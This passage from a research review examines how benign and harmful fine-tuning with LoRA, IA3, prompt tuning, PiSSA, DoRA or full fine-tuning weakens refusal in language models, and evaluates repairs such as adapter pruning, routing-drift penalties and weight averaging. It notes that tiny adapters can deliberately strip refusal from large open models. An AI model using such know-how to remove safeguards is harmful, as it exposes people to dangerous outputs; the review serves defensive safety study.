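This is also the closest any of these studies comes to comparing placements on both task performance and refusal. However, the lower-layer model learned more than the upper-layer one, so part of its loss of refusal might come from the extra learning rather than from which layers were trained. Stopping its training at a loss of about 1.54, the upper-layer model's level, would have separated the two explanations. The training data also contained harmful examples, so the result may not hold for fully benign fine-tuning.

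Training the later layers seems safer here than training the earlier ones, although Cao and colleagues saw the damage mostly in later layers. These findings are consistent if changes to early weights disturb the information that later layers use to refuse.

Knowing which layers are sensitive to safety may be more useful for choosing training data than for choosing which layers to freeze. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) uses the activations of such layers to find harmless-looking training examples that weaken safety. Removing those examples before fine-tuning reduced the damage to safety.

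### Removing part of a trained adapter

A developer can also train the whole adapter, then delete the parts that seem to have harmed refusal. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) chooses these parts by comparing the adapter with the change that chat training made to the model.

For each adapted matrix, they subtract the weights of the base model, which has had no chat training, from those of the chat model. Call the difference M. They then build a projection P from M:

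P = M(MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ

Multiplying the adapter's update ΔW by P keeps the part that lies in the output directions M uses and discards the rest. The distance

d = ‖ΔW − PΔW‖

is the size of the discarded part. A large d means that much of the update lies outside the directions that chat training changed, which Ao and colleagues take as a sign of risk.

Their score, called E-DIEM, subtracts the average distance across layers and rescales the result:

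E-DIEM = (s_max − s_min)/IQR × (d − average d)

Here s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest distances considered, and IQR is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the distances, which is less sensitive to outliers than the standard deviation. The default is to delete the adapter from the ten layers with the highest scores, which returns those layers to their original weights.

This measure is hard to interpret. The average and the scaling are the same for every layer, so only d determines how the layers rank and which ten score highest. If M is square and has full rank, P leaves every update unchanged and d is zero. The measure is therefore informative only when M has a lower rank, or when the calculation excludes its weakest directions.

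Ao and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices. They counted a harmful request as answered if the reply contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases, and scored the task by ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. Each cell gives the result before and after pruning.

| Model | Training data | Harmful requests not refused | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
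| Llama-2-7B | Harmless instructions | 25.2% → 4.6% | 24.6 → 25.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | Instructions, some harmful | 80.8% → 7.2% | 24.3 → 25.3 |
| Gemma-7B | Instructions, some harmful | 85.3% → 14.3% | 27.6 → 27.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | Summaries, some harmful examples | 25.3% → 6.9% | 31.0 → 30.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Summaries, some harmful examples | 22.5% → 5.7% | 30.9 → 31.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Summaries, some harmful examples | 23.5% → 8.9% | 35.4 → 37.8 |
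| Gemma-7B | Summaries, some harmful examples | 70.5% → 25.6% | 32.6 → 34.3 |

Pruning restored much of the refusal, and the task score barely fell in one case and rose in the others. Part of the adapter seems to have damaged refusal while contributing little to the task, which favors the incidental explanation. The first row is most relevant to ordinary users because its training data was harmless.

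It is less clear that the method finds the layers responsible. Ao and colleagues didn't try deleting ten layers at random, so some of the benefit may come from making the update smaller. Lee and colleagues ran a similar check on a related method that projects the adapter's update instead of deleting it. After one form of harmful training, projection restored refusal to 88–96%. Shrinking each matrix's update to the size it had after projection, without changing its direction, restored refusal to 48–78%. The update's direction mattered, but shrinking it accounted for a good part of the repair.

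It is also puzzling that pruning more layers did not steadily bring the model's refusal rate closer to the original's. In the summary task with Llama-2-7B, the original failed to refuse 5.2% of harmful requests, while deleting five, ten, fifteen and twenty layers left 7.9%, 6.9%, 7.6% and 8.6% unrefused. These differences are small enough to be noise, so they give little reason to think ten layers is special. In the instruction experiment with some harmful data, the pruned Llama model even refused more often than the original, which left 15.5% of requests unrefused.

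The choice of layers may not be critical either. An older method, SafeLoRA, flagged mostly the first and last layers, while E-DIEM flagged layers throughout the network. Both reduced the harm substantially, although SafeLoRA replaces the flagged updates with projected ones. If modifying such different sets of layers reduces the harm, the damage probably depends on the combined changes in many layers.

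### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which adds another component that fine-tuning can disturb. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, in place of one large one. A small gating network gives every expert a weight for each word, and only the few with the highest weights run. Earlier work found that harmful requests consistently activate certain experts, and that switching these off makes the model much less safe.

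Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, measured how fine-tuning changes this routing. For a harmful request, let pᵢ be the share of routing weight that the original model gives to expert i, and qᵢ the share in the fine-tuned model. The routing drift is

Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

which is zero if the two models route the request identically and grows as they diverge. In three models with 7 to 16 billion parameters, drift increased during training and closely tracked the rise in harmful answers. This happened on harmless instruction data as well, though the changes were larger when the data included harmful examples.

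The adapters in these runs covered only attention matrices. The gating networks kept their original weights, but they routed tokens to different experts because their inputs from the attention layers had changed. Freezing the gating networks wouldn't have prevented the drift, even though they seem to be the component that matters.

Two quantities that both grow during training tend to correlate even if neither causes the other. *SafeMoE*, a later talk by Kim, Song and colleagues, tests causation more directly. Restoring the original model's routing weights in a fine-tuned model reduced its harmful answers, so routing drift does seem to cause some of the damage.

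Their defense, also called SafeMoE, pauses training at intervals to penalize routing drift on 100 harmful requests. On a dialogue-summary task with one harmful example for every ten ordinary ones, it reduced the harmful-response rate from 62% to 5% in OLMoE, from 49% to 0% in Qwen1.5-MoE and from 70% to 1% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Task scores changed by a point or less. Adding safe examples to the data was less effective, leaving rates of 46%, 11% and 25%, respectively. On a database-query task, OLMoE's rate was still 17% with SafeMoE.

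In OLMoE, routing drifted most in the upper layers, and penalizing drift only in the upper half worked about as well as penalizing it everywhere. Under full fine-tuning, where the experts could also change, the penalty reduced harmful answers from 58% to 2% with no loss on the task. Kim and colleagues tested the penalty only on data that contained harmful examples, so its benefit in benign fine-tuning is still inferred from the drift measurements. They also found that adapters with about 0.01% of the model's parameters were enough to deliberately remove refusal behavior from open models with over 100 billion parameters.

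Mixture-of-experts models don't necessarily lose refusal behavior more easily than dense models. Cao and colleagues included one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in their fine-tuning tests on harmless data. In the runs that weakened its refusal, it answered 11% to 22% of harmful requests, about the same as the dense Qwen3-32B.

### Do the most useful matrices cost the most refusal?

It is unknown whether attention or MLP adapters cause a greater loss of refusal. Thinking Machines found that MLP adapters learn tasks better, but there is no matching comparison of how much refusal a model loses with each type when it is fine-tuned on harmless data. Results from Cao and colleagues show that attention adapters can still do considerable damage to refusal. MLP adapters might do more damage because they change the model more effectively, or less because they reach the same task score with a smaller change.

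Lost refusal behavior may be harder to restore when adapters cover more of the network's matrices. After harmful training of Llama-3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues deleted the two strongest directions from each adapter's update. This restored 99% of the original refusal when the adapters covered only the attention matrices, but 74% when they also covered the MLP matrices. The adapters covering both also had more parameters, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of placement from that of capacity.

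In the Llama experiment with five harmful examples, training the lower layers improved task performance the most and also reduced refusal the most. This suggests that training the layers more useful for the task weakens refusal more. But the experiment covered only one model and one task, and the lower layers had learned more by the time of the test.

The missing experiment is fairly simple. Someone could train an MLP adapter and an attention adapter of nearly equal size, like the pair that Thinking Machines compared, on harmless data until they reach the same task score, then count the harmful answers each model gives. The same method could compare early, middle and late layers. Until someone does this, developers have no good evidence for choosing one type of adapter over the other to protect refusal.

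## Do other kinds of adapter, or full fine-tuning, preserve refusal better?

No kind of adapter reliably preserves refusal, and neither does full fine-tuning. In the largest comparison on harmless data, LoRA usually preserved refusal better than methods that only add learned inputs to the model, even though LoRA trains more parameters. This is evidence against the idea that capacity alone determines how much refusal a model loses. LoRA and full fine-tuning change the weights in clearly different ways, but much of the difference in their effect on refusal seems to come from the settings people use with each.

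### How the alternatives change a model

IA3 trains one multiplier for each feature it rescales. All the multipliers start at 1, so training begins from the original model. If l is the list of multipliers for the outputs of a weight matrix W, the new matrix is diag(l)W, where diag(l) has the multipliers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, IA3 trains 4,096 numbers, an eighth as many as a rank-4 LoRA adapter, yet the resulting change to W can have full rank.

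Prompt tuning puts a few dozen learned vectors in front of the user's text, as if they were extra words, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. P-tuning does the same, except that a small network generates the vectors during training. Prefix tuning adds learned vectors at every layer.

DoRA splits each column of a weight matrix W into a length and a direction. It trains the lengths directly and uses a LoRA update to change the directions. PiSSA has the same form as LoRA, but it initializes the adapter matrices B and A with the r strongest singular components of W and freezes the rest of W. Training then moves B and A away from their initial values, so the total change to W can have rank up to 2r.

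### A comparison of 235 fine-tuned models

Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, chose their methods partly by popularity. Of the nearly 50,000 adapters they examined on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, about 96% used LoRA, while only 640 used prompt tuning and 100 used IA3.

The researchers applied LoRA, IA3, prompt tuning and P-tuning to the chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, using about 20,800 examples from one of two cleaned collections of conversations. Some runs used example answers, and others used pairs of better and worse answers. Three repeats of each setup produced 264 models. They dropped 10 that gave invalid output and 19 that had become very poor at conversation, which left 235.

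Each model received the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues compiled, 30 in each of eleven categories such as malware, fraud and privacy violations. The safety score was the percentage of answers that a classifier labeled safe. Across all the models, the score fell by an average of 2.6 points, which could be due to chance.

LoRA and IA3 often kept or improved safety, while prompt tuning and P-tuning tended to reduce it. IA3 did significantly better than both prompt-based methods, and LoRA did significantly better than P-tuning. IA3 was the most consistent, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points against 10.9 for P-tuning. P-tuning lowered safety in all eleven categories and prompt tuning in seven, while LoRA and IA3 each improved it in six.

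The base model also mattered. Gemma was the only one with a significant average decline, and it became less safe in every category. Llama barely changed. Mistral varied the most, often improving with LoRA or IA3 and getting much worse with P-tuning. Only 55% of Mistral's answers were safe before fine-tuning, compared with 84% to 94% for the other three models, so it had the most room to improve. It probably accounts for much of the average gain from LoRA.

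The dataset, number of passes, learning rate and type of training had no consistent effect on safety. The learning rate result is surprising because the two rates differed fiftyfold, and other studies found that a much smaller increase did a lot of damage. One possible reason is that the analysis excluded models with invalid output, most of which had been trained at the higher rate, so it left out some of the most extreme runs.

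Another 96 models, trained on programming examples, became significantly less safe overall. Their results didn't differ significantly from those of matching models trained on conversations. The largest losses in safety again came from the prompt-based methods.

### Why the prompt-based methods did badly

Prompt-based methods train few parameters. In a model with word vectors of length 4,096, prompt tuning with twenty learned vectors trains 81,920 parameters. Rank-4 LoRA adapters on three 4,096 by 4,096 matrices train 98,304, and a model has dozens of such matrices. Prompt tuning also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the rank of its weight change is zero. If parameter count or rank determined the loss of refusal, prompt tuning should have done the least damage.

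Taraghi and colleagues also varied the size of each adapter or, for IA3, its placement. The changes below are averages over the four base models.

| Method | Settings | Change in safety score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Rank 4, 8, 16 | +4.9, +6.1, +7.1 |
| IA3 | Two sets of matrices | +1.0, +0.9 |
| Prompt tuning | 20, 50, 100 vectors | −6.3, −8.2, −13.2 |
| P-tuning | 20, 50, 100 vectors | −15.3, +2.3, +2.6 |

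They conclude that these settings change the size of the effects but not the broad pattern. The P-tuning results don't fit that conclusion well. With 50 or 100 vectors, P-tuning improved safety, and by more than IA3 did. The main experiments used 20 vectors, so P-tuning's last-place ranking depends on that choice. But none of the safety differences between sizes was statistically significant, and each setting had only four base models.

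After training, both prompt-based methods consist of a list of vectors in front of the user's text. At 100 vectors they have the same form and size, yet their safety changes differ by almost 16 points. If that gap is real, it must come from how the vectors were trained.

The initial values of the adapter's parameters may explain part of the damage. LoRA and IA3 start with the original model unchanged, but prompt-based methods usually start with random vectors, which can disturb the model before training begins. Taraghi and colleagues used the same two learning rates for every method. When Qi and colleagues trained on harmless data with the recommended settings, the learning rate for prefix tuning was 100 times that for LoRA. At a rate suited to LoRA, learned prompts may stay close to their random initial values, and adding more of them would then do more harm, as it did with prompt tuning.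 Taraghi and colleagues call for tests of other initial values.

The prompt-based models were also worse at their task. A judge model rated the conversation of IA3 models significantly higher than both prompt-based kinds, and LoRA models higher than P-tuned ones. Among the prompt-based models, the less safe ones also tended to be worse at conversation. Some of the lost safety may therefore be part of a general decline in the model, which is a different problem from losing refusal while learning the task well.

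### LoRA against full fine-tuning

An appendix to the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues gives an early comparison of four ways to train Llama-2-7b-Chat. One was LLaMA-Adapter, which feeds learned vectors into the attention of the upper layers through a gate that starts closed. The table gives the share of harmful requests whose answers received the worst harmfulness grade.

| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LLaMA-Adapter | Prefix tuning |
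|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (harmless) | 16.1% | 25.2% | 26.4% | 24.8% |
| Harmful examples | 80.0% | 80.6% | 67.6% | 42.4% |

On harmless data, most of full fine-tuning's apparent safety advantage over the three adapters came from its larger batch size. It used batches of 128 examples, while the adapters used batches of 16. When Qi and colleagues repeated full fine-tuning with batches of 16 in a separate test, the rate of harmful answers rose to 23.6%, which is about five fewer harmful answers out of 330 than with LoRA.

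When the researchers set out to remove refusal deliberately, they searched for good settings for each method, but prefix tuning still removed only about half as much refusal as LoRA. The form of the adapter may therefore matter more when training aims directly at refusal. A learned prefix leaves all the original weights in place, which could limit how much it can change the model's behavior. The difference offers little protection for open models, since anyone who wants to remove refusal can use LoRA.

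Newer comparisons also depend on the learning rate. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes training small models on another model's responses to help them resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal. In Gemma-2-2B, the training instead raised the jailbreak success rate from 5.0% to 21.6% with LoRA and to 19.8% with full fine-tuning. The researchers had lowered the learning rate for full fine-tuning. In the PATCHER experiments, which used the same rate for both methods, full fine-tuning removed much more refusal than LoRA.

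### Learning less and forgetting less

Loss of refusal might be a case of forgetting, the general tendency of a model to lose old abilities as it learns new ones. If so, LoRA should preserve refusal better than full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) reports that an earlier paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024), found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning when trained on maths and code, but didn't match full fine-tuning's performance on code.

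Later work finds that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning only in some settings. Thinking Machines found in 2025 that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning until the adapter runs out of capacity, while Dennis and colleagues found in 2026 that it performs much worse when models have to follow a flowchart.

The finding that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning also has exceptions. To check whether LoRA forgets less only because it learns less, Shuttleworth and colleagues compared models with equal task accuracy. LoRA still forgot less in most comparisons, but at high learning rates it forgot more than full fine-tuning, with almost no difference in accuracy on the new task. It also lost earlier skills faster when a model was trained on six tasks in a row.

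They traced this forgetting to a feature of the weights. After full fine-tuning, the strongest singular directions of a weight matrix are nearly the same as before. After LoRA, some of the strongest are new and nearly perpendicular to every original direction. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions. Formally, a singular vector y of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder dimension if

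maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where the x's are the original matrix's singular vectors and ε is a chosen threshold. In Llama-2-7B, the researchers found intruder dimensions in LoRA models at ranks up to 256, but not in a model trained at rank 2048. They also found them with PiSSA and three other LoRA variants. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any among the ten strongest directions.

To test whether these directions cause forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest one in each matrix. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on maths with a rank-256 adapter, cutting its strength to 30% of its original value undid a third of the forgetting and lowered task accuracy by only 0.1%. Much of the forgetting was therefore unnecessary for the task. Weakening the model's original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse.

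Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out when an intruder dimension should appear. Their formula gives the factor by which someone would have to scale a trained adapter's update for one to emerge in a given layer:

s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA))

Here γ is the multiplier α/r, σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of the product of the adapter's two matrices, and θ̄ is the strength at which a new direction stands out from those already in W. Suppose θ̄ is 6. If γσ₁(BA) is 3, then s* is 2, and an intruder dimension appears only if the update is doubled. If γσ₁(BA) is 12, then s* is 0.5, and the intruder dimension is already there. Full fine-tuning spreads its change over so many directions that each one stays far below θ̄.

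They tested the formula on 18 adapters and seven models. Given one layer with an intruder dimension and one without, it ranked the two correctly about 89% of the time. Its estimate of the threshold was within a factor of two for 82% of layers, but assigning every layer its adapter's median threshold did equally well. At rank 256, the share of layers with intruder dimensions ranged from 0% in OLMo-2-7B to 91% in Mistral-7B. Using the formula to limit each layer's update reduced forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model without hurting task performance.

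LoRA's form makes intruder dimensions possible, but the strength of the update determines whether they appear. That strength depends on α, the learning rate and the length of training. This fits the incidental explanation, at least for forgetting.

Neither study measured refusal, but models can probably lose it without intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning almost never creates them, yet it weakened refusal in Llama-2 and Gemma-2. Results from OLMo-2 also hint at this. Xie and Alanwar found no intruder dimensions in OLMo-2-7B after training it on maths, and Cao and colleagues found that maths training weakened refusal in the larger OLMo-2-13B.

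### What both kinds of training leave in place

LoRA and full fine-tuning also have something in common. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how well three chat models predicted various texts before and after each kind of training. For each set of texts, they calculated the correlation between the original model's losses and the fine-tuned model's. A correlation near 1 means that both models predict the same texts worst.

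For harmful content, the correlation was about 0.99 in all three LoRA models and between 0.85 and 0.99 in the fully fine-tuned ones. For other material, such as code, medical questions and general instructions, it ranged from −0.47 to 0.86.

They then examined the loss landscape, which describes how the loss changes as the weights change. They shifted the weights slightly along two directions, measured the loss at 400 points, and compared the curvature of the resulting surfaces before and after fine-tuning. Their measure of difference is

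(1 − |correlation of the curvatures|) × 100%

The main experiment appears to have used full fine-tuning. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the difference was 1.5% for harmful content and 20.4% for general data in that experiment, compared with 12.8% and 72.0% with LoRA. LoRA preserved the ordering of the losses slightly better, but full fine-tuning seems to have preserved the curvature better, so neither has a clear advantage.

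Bach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning displaces safety behavior without erasing it. The loss landscape alone is weak evidence for this, because it can keep its shape even when the model loses refusal. The LoRA models answered 21% to 26% of harmful requests, up from at most 1.4% before fine-tuning. A correlation ignores any overall rise or fall in the loss, and a loss taken over a whole text gives little weight to the first few words of an answer, where refusals usually begin.

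Stronger support comes from their repair method, which uses the landscape to make small corrections. It reduced the harmful-response rate to between 0% and 3% in the LoRA models. In two fully fine-tuned models, the rate fell from 52% to 22.5% and from 42% to 10.5%. The fully fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers before and after repair, but these experiments weren't designed to compare the two kinds of training, and different settings could explain the gap.

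### Adapters of equal size

LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA have almost the same number of parameters at a given rank, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of the adapter's form. *SaLoRA* (2025), which proposes an adapter designed to protect refusal, compares all three. The researchers trained four chat models on Alpaca for one pass and had a safety classifier judge their answers to about 150 harmful requests. Each cell gives the harmful-response rate at rank 16, then at rank 32.

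| Model | Before training | LoRA | DoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 23.7%, 31.7% | 23.7%, 25.3% | 31.7%, 35.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.0% | 15.7%, 13.8% | 18.8%, 16.7% | 17.4%, 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 11.7%, 8.7% | 10.1%, 9.4% | 13.8%, 14.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8% | 82.5%, 71.7% | 64.5%, 66.7% | 83.3%, 86.9% |

LoRA, PiSSA and DoRA all weakened refusal in every model. Models tuned with PiSSA gave more harmful answers than those tuned with LoRA in all eight comparisons, by about 5 points on average. DoRA did better than LoRA in four comparisons, worse in three and the same in one.

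PiSSA's higher rates may come from larger weight changes during training. All the runs used the same learning rate, but LoRA starts B at zero, whereas PiSSA builds both of its matrices from the strongest parts of W. A step of the same size can therefore change the product of PiSSA's matrices more. Tuning the learning rate for each method might shrink the difference in refusal, as it shrank the difference in task performance in tests by Lee, Ko and colleagues.

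A second experiment measured both task accuracy and refusal. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on common-sense questions and tested it on eight sets of such questions. Each cell gives the average accuracy, then the harmful-response rate.

| Rank | LoRA | DoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 59.2%, 7.8% | 61.3%, 2.9% | 61.2%, 5.8% |
| 32 | 60.5%, 5.8% | 61.9%, 7.8% | 61.9%, 9.4% |
| 64 | 62.8%, 8.5% | 63.5%, 9.4% | 65.9%, 10.1% |

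At ranks 16 and 32, DoRA and PiSSA were almost equally accurate, and their harmful-response rates differed by less than 3 points, or a few answers. PiSSA at rank 64 was the most accurate and also gave harmful answers most often. Across all runs, more accurate models tended to give more harmful answers (a correlation of about 0.57), but nine runs are too few to be confident of this. If the pattern is real, it would mean that how much a model learned mattered more than the type of adapter.

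These experiments also provide evidence on the effect of rank in benign fine-tuning, which so far came mainly from image models. On the common-sense questions, models trained with each of the three methods gave more harmful answers at rank 64 than at rank 16. On Alpaca, doubling LoRA's rank raised the harmful-response rate in one model and lowered it in three. Taraghi and colleagues found that safety improved slightly with rank. Whether a higher rank makes a model more or less safe seems to depend on the model and data.

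Among adapters of similar size and task score, the type of adapter predicts little about how much refusal is lost. A developer has no good reason to switch from LoRA to DoRA or full fine-tuning just to preserve refusal. IA3 is worth trying if it learns the task well enough, because it changed safety the least. Prompt-based methods need more caution because their results varied a lot with the prompt's length and how it was trained.

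## How much of the measured damage comes from training settings and measurement?

Training settings and measurement probably account for a large part of the measured damage, but not all of it. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) reduced one chat model's harmful answers after benign fine-tuning from 16% to about 5% by changing only the training settings. Measurement errors can add or hide several percentage points, which is about the size of many reported gaps between adapter ranks. The damage is still real, since some harmless datasets weaken refusal even in studies that measure it carefully. But its size is weak evidence about adapter capacity unless the researchers controlled for both training settings and measurement error.

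### Gentler training settings

Kim and colleagues argue that benign fine-tuning often weakens refusal because people choose poor settings, and that a model can learn a task without losing refusal behavior. Most of their runs used full fine-tuning. They started from Qi and colleagues' settings and varied the learning rate, the batch size and the amount of gradient accumulation (adding up gradients from several batches before each weight update).

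Larger batches and more gradient accumulation average each update over more examples, so each pass through the data has fewer updates. One pass through Dolly's roughly 14,400 examples takes 900 updates with batches of 16 but only 56 with batches of 256. To make up for the slower learning, the researchers trained for more passes at the gentler settings.

They measured harm with 520 harmful requests, and conversation with MT-Bench, a test in which a judge model grades answers from 1 to 10. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, including a weight-averaging method that they propose:

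| Training data | Method | Conversation score | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Ordinary settings | 4.46 | 16.0% |
| Dolly | Tuned settings | 4.89 | 4.6% |
| Dolly | Weight averaging | 4.33 | 2.7% |
| Alpaca | Ordinary settings | 4.98 | 18.5% |
| Alpaca | Tuned settings | 4.67 | 8.1% |
| Alpaca | Weight averaging | 5.38 | 3.1% |

On Dolly, changing the batch size and learning rate cut the number of harmful answers from 83 to 24, a 71% reduction, and raised the conversation score slightly. On Alpaca, the score fell slightly. These small score differences mean little, because the paper gives both 3.88 and 4.46 for what looks like the same ordinary Dolly model. The large drop in harmful answers suggests that a model can learn from Dolly without losing most of the refusal behavior it lost under the original settings.

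Refusal seems to be more fragile than conversational ability. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the original model's weights, refusal disappeared at a noise level that lowered the conversation score only slightly. Fine-tuned models whose weights had moved further from the original also tended to give more harmful answers. The researchers explain this with an idea from earlier work, the "safety basin", which is a region around the original weights where the model keeps refusing. Large or erratic training steps can move the model out of this region even if it could have learned the task inside it.

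The biggest weakness of this evidence is the conversation test. A chat model can already hold a conversation before fine-tuning, so a model that barely changed would keep its refusals and its score without learning anything from the new data. This may have happened at some of the settings, since the learning rates for a one-billion-parameter Llama model went as low as a thousandth of the usual one. A better test would use a task that the original model does badly.

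The tuned models also scored 5 to 9 points lower than the ordinary fine-tuned ones on complex but harmless requests, so some of the added caution was probably misplaced. The conversation score doesn't reflect this drop. Tuning worked less well in other model families, reducing harmful answers from 63% to 13% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 49% to 18% in a three-billion-parameter Phi-3. Without rates for the original models on the same test, it's unclear how much of the remaining 13% and 18% came from fine-tuning.

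Kim and colleagues measured both conversation and harm while looking for good settings. A developer who tuned only for the task might choose different settings and lose more of the model's refusal behavior. The models Kim and colleagues tested are also all small and now old, with at most seven billion parameters.

Their main results concern benign data. They also tested a dataset designed to make models obedient, and with tuned training settings the harmful-response rate on that dataset fell from 46% to zero. This helps a company that controls the training run, but someone who wants to remove refusal wouldn't choose those settings.

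### Averaging the weights during training

Searching for good settings takes many runs, so Kim and colleagues propose a method that works with fixed settings. It keeps a running average of the model's weights, called an exponential moving average. The average starts at the original model. After each training step, the optimizer has produced new weights θₜ, and the method mixes them into the average:

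θ̄ₜ = ρθ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ)θₜ

Here θ̄ₜ₋₁ is the average after the previous step, and ρ sets how much of it to keep. At the end of training, the developer uses the averaged weights.

The Dolly model gave harmful answers to 2.7% of requests with ρ at 0.25 and to 10.2% with ρ at 0.01. With ρ at 0.4 it gave none, but its conversation score fell to 3.29, so it had either lost much of its ability to converse or learned little. When the researchers updated the average only every five or ten steps, instead of at every step, the rate of harmful answers stayed at 12% to 13%.

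The formula doesn't explain these results very well. At ρ = 0.25, the newest weights make up 75% of the average, the weights one step earlier 19%, and the weights two steps earlier 5%. After ten steps, the original model's share is 0.25¹⁰, less than a millionth. An average weighted so heavily toward recent steps should end up almost exactly where ordinary training does.

Perhaps each new step starts from the average instead. If the optimizer's step is Δₜ, then θₜ = θ̄ₜ₋₁ + Δₜ, and the rule becomes

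θ̄ₜ = θ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ)Δₜ

This is the same as making every step a quarter smaller, which also seems too mild to prevent five-sixths of the harmful answers. The researchers' implementation may pull the model back toward its original weights more strongly than the formula does. They got a similar effect more simply by mixing the original weights back into a model after training. An equal mix apparently brought harmful answers below 3% and hardly changed the conversation score. So staying near the original weights seems to preserve refusal, but it is unclear why the averaging method works so well.

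Kim and colleagues include LoRA only as a comparison. On Dolly, the harmful-response rate was 3.7% with LoRA and 16% with ordinary full fine-tuning. They attribute the difference to LoRA's smaller changes to the weights. But if they trained LoRA at the same learning rate as full fine-tuning, it may have learned less, since LoRA usually needs a rate about ten times higher.

### Which harmless examples do the damage

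The training data can matter as much as the settings. Kim and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on samples of Orca, another collection of instructions and answers, similar in size to Dolly and Alpaca. These models gave harmful answers to at most 0.2% of requests and scored about as well on conversation as the models trained on Alpaca.

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored the risk of each harmless training example by whether learning from it would move the weights more toward an unsafe version of the model or toward a safer one. They then used rank-8 adapters to fine-tune separate models on five groups of 1,000 examples, from the riskiest to the safest. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the harmful-response rates were 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3%. All the adapters had the same rank, placement and learning rate, so capacity can't account for any of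 the difference.

Lowering the learning rate helped even with the riskiest examples. At a fifth of the rate, the model trained on that group gave harmful answers to 13.9% of requests instead of 71%. But Wang and colleagues don't report how well the models learned from Dolly at each rate, so, as with the conversation scores, the model trained at the lower rate may have learned less. In the PATCHER experiments, by contrast, the lower learning rate was better for both refusal and maths accuracy.

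A low learning rate doesn't protect refusal if training goes on long enough. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for ten passes over 5,000 Dolly examples at a tenth of their main learning rate, and the weights moved steadily toward the unsafe version of the model. The safety score of its answers at first fell only from about 5 to 4, but later dropped below 1, even though the weights were by then moving more slowly. This fits a model leaving a safety basin, and suggests that the total distance the weights move matters more than the size of each step.

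Other studies found less evidence that changing the training settings reduces the damage. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* found no consistent effect of the learning rate, although it excluded many of the most extreme runs. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* tried learning rates across a twentyfold range, and none made the models safer overall. After the same training, jailbreaks also succeeded more often in three larger models, by 8.4 points in Llama-2-13B, 6.8 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.9 in Qwen3-14B.

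*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples severely damaged refusal. The researchers measured how much each example's gradient conflicted with safety. In one model, avoiding the examples that conflicted most lowered the harmful-response rate from 83% to 54%. In every model they had trained to refuse, even the least conflicting examples raised the rate from zero to above 52%. They conclude that general drift in the weights is enough to disrupt refusal. Choosing data carefully therefore isn't a complete remedy, though a smaller learning rate might have reduced the drift.

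Some evidence suggests that the damage comes from new content rather than from the mechanics of fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model with LoRA on Dolly and Alpaca. They then repeated the training with the same questions but with answers the model itself had generated. Harmful answers rose much less, and with Dolly they fell after the first pass. The adapter had the same capacity both times, but it had less to change when the model had generated the answers, which fits the finding that distance from the original weights matters.

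### Measuring learning as well as harm

Vishnubhotla and colleagues avoided the problem with conversation scores by using tasks with checkable answers for four of their five datasets: maths problems, science questions that call for reasoning, multiple-choice science questions and yes-or-no reading questions. The fifth, Alpaca, has no standard accuracy score. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on each dataset. For each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, they tried ranks 16 and 64 and two adapter placements, and saved the adapter after each of five passes through the data. They tested the resulting 400 adapters on 1,840 harmful requests from four collections.

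The table shows some of the adapters with the highest task accuracy, the ones a developer would most likely choose. The harm figures are the percentages of answers that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, flagged as unsafe.

| Model | Task | Accuracy before → after (%) | Flagged answers before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | 45.9 → 68.5 | 5.1 → 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Science reasoning | 48.1 → 74.1 | 5.1 → 3.6 |
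| Qwen3-8B | Maths | 44.4 → 76.8 | 6.8 → 7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Science reasoning | 23.7 → 77.7 | 6.8 → 5.7 |
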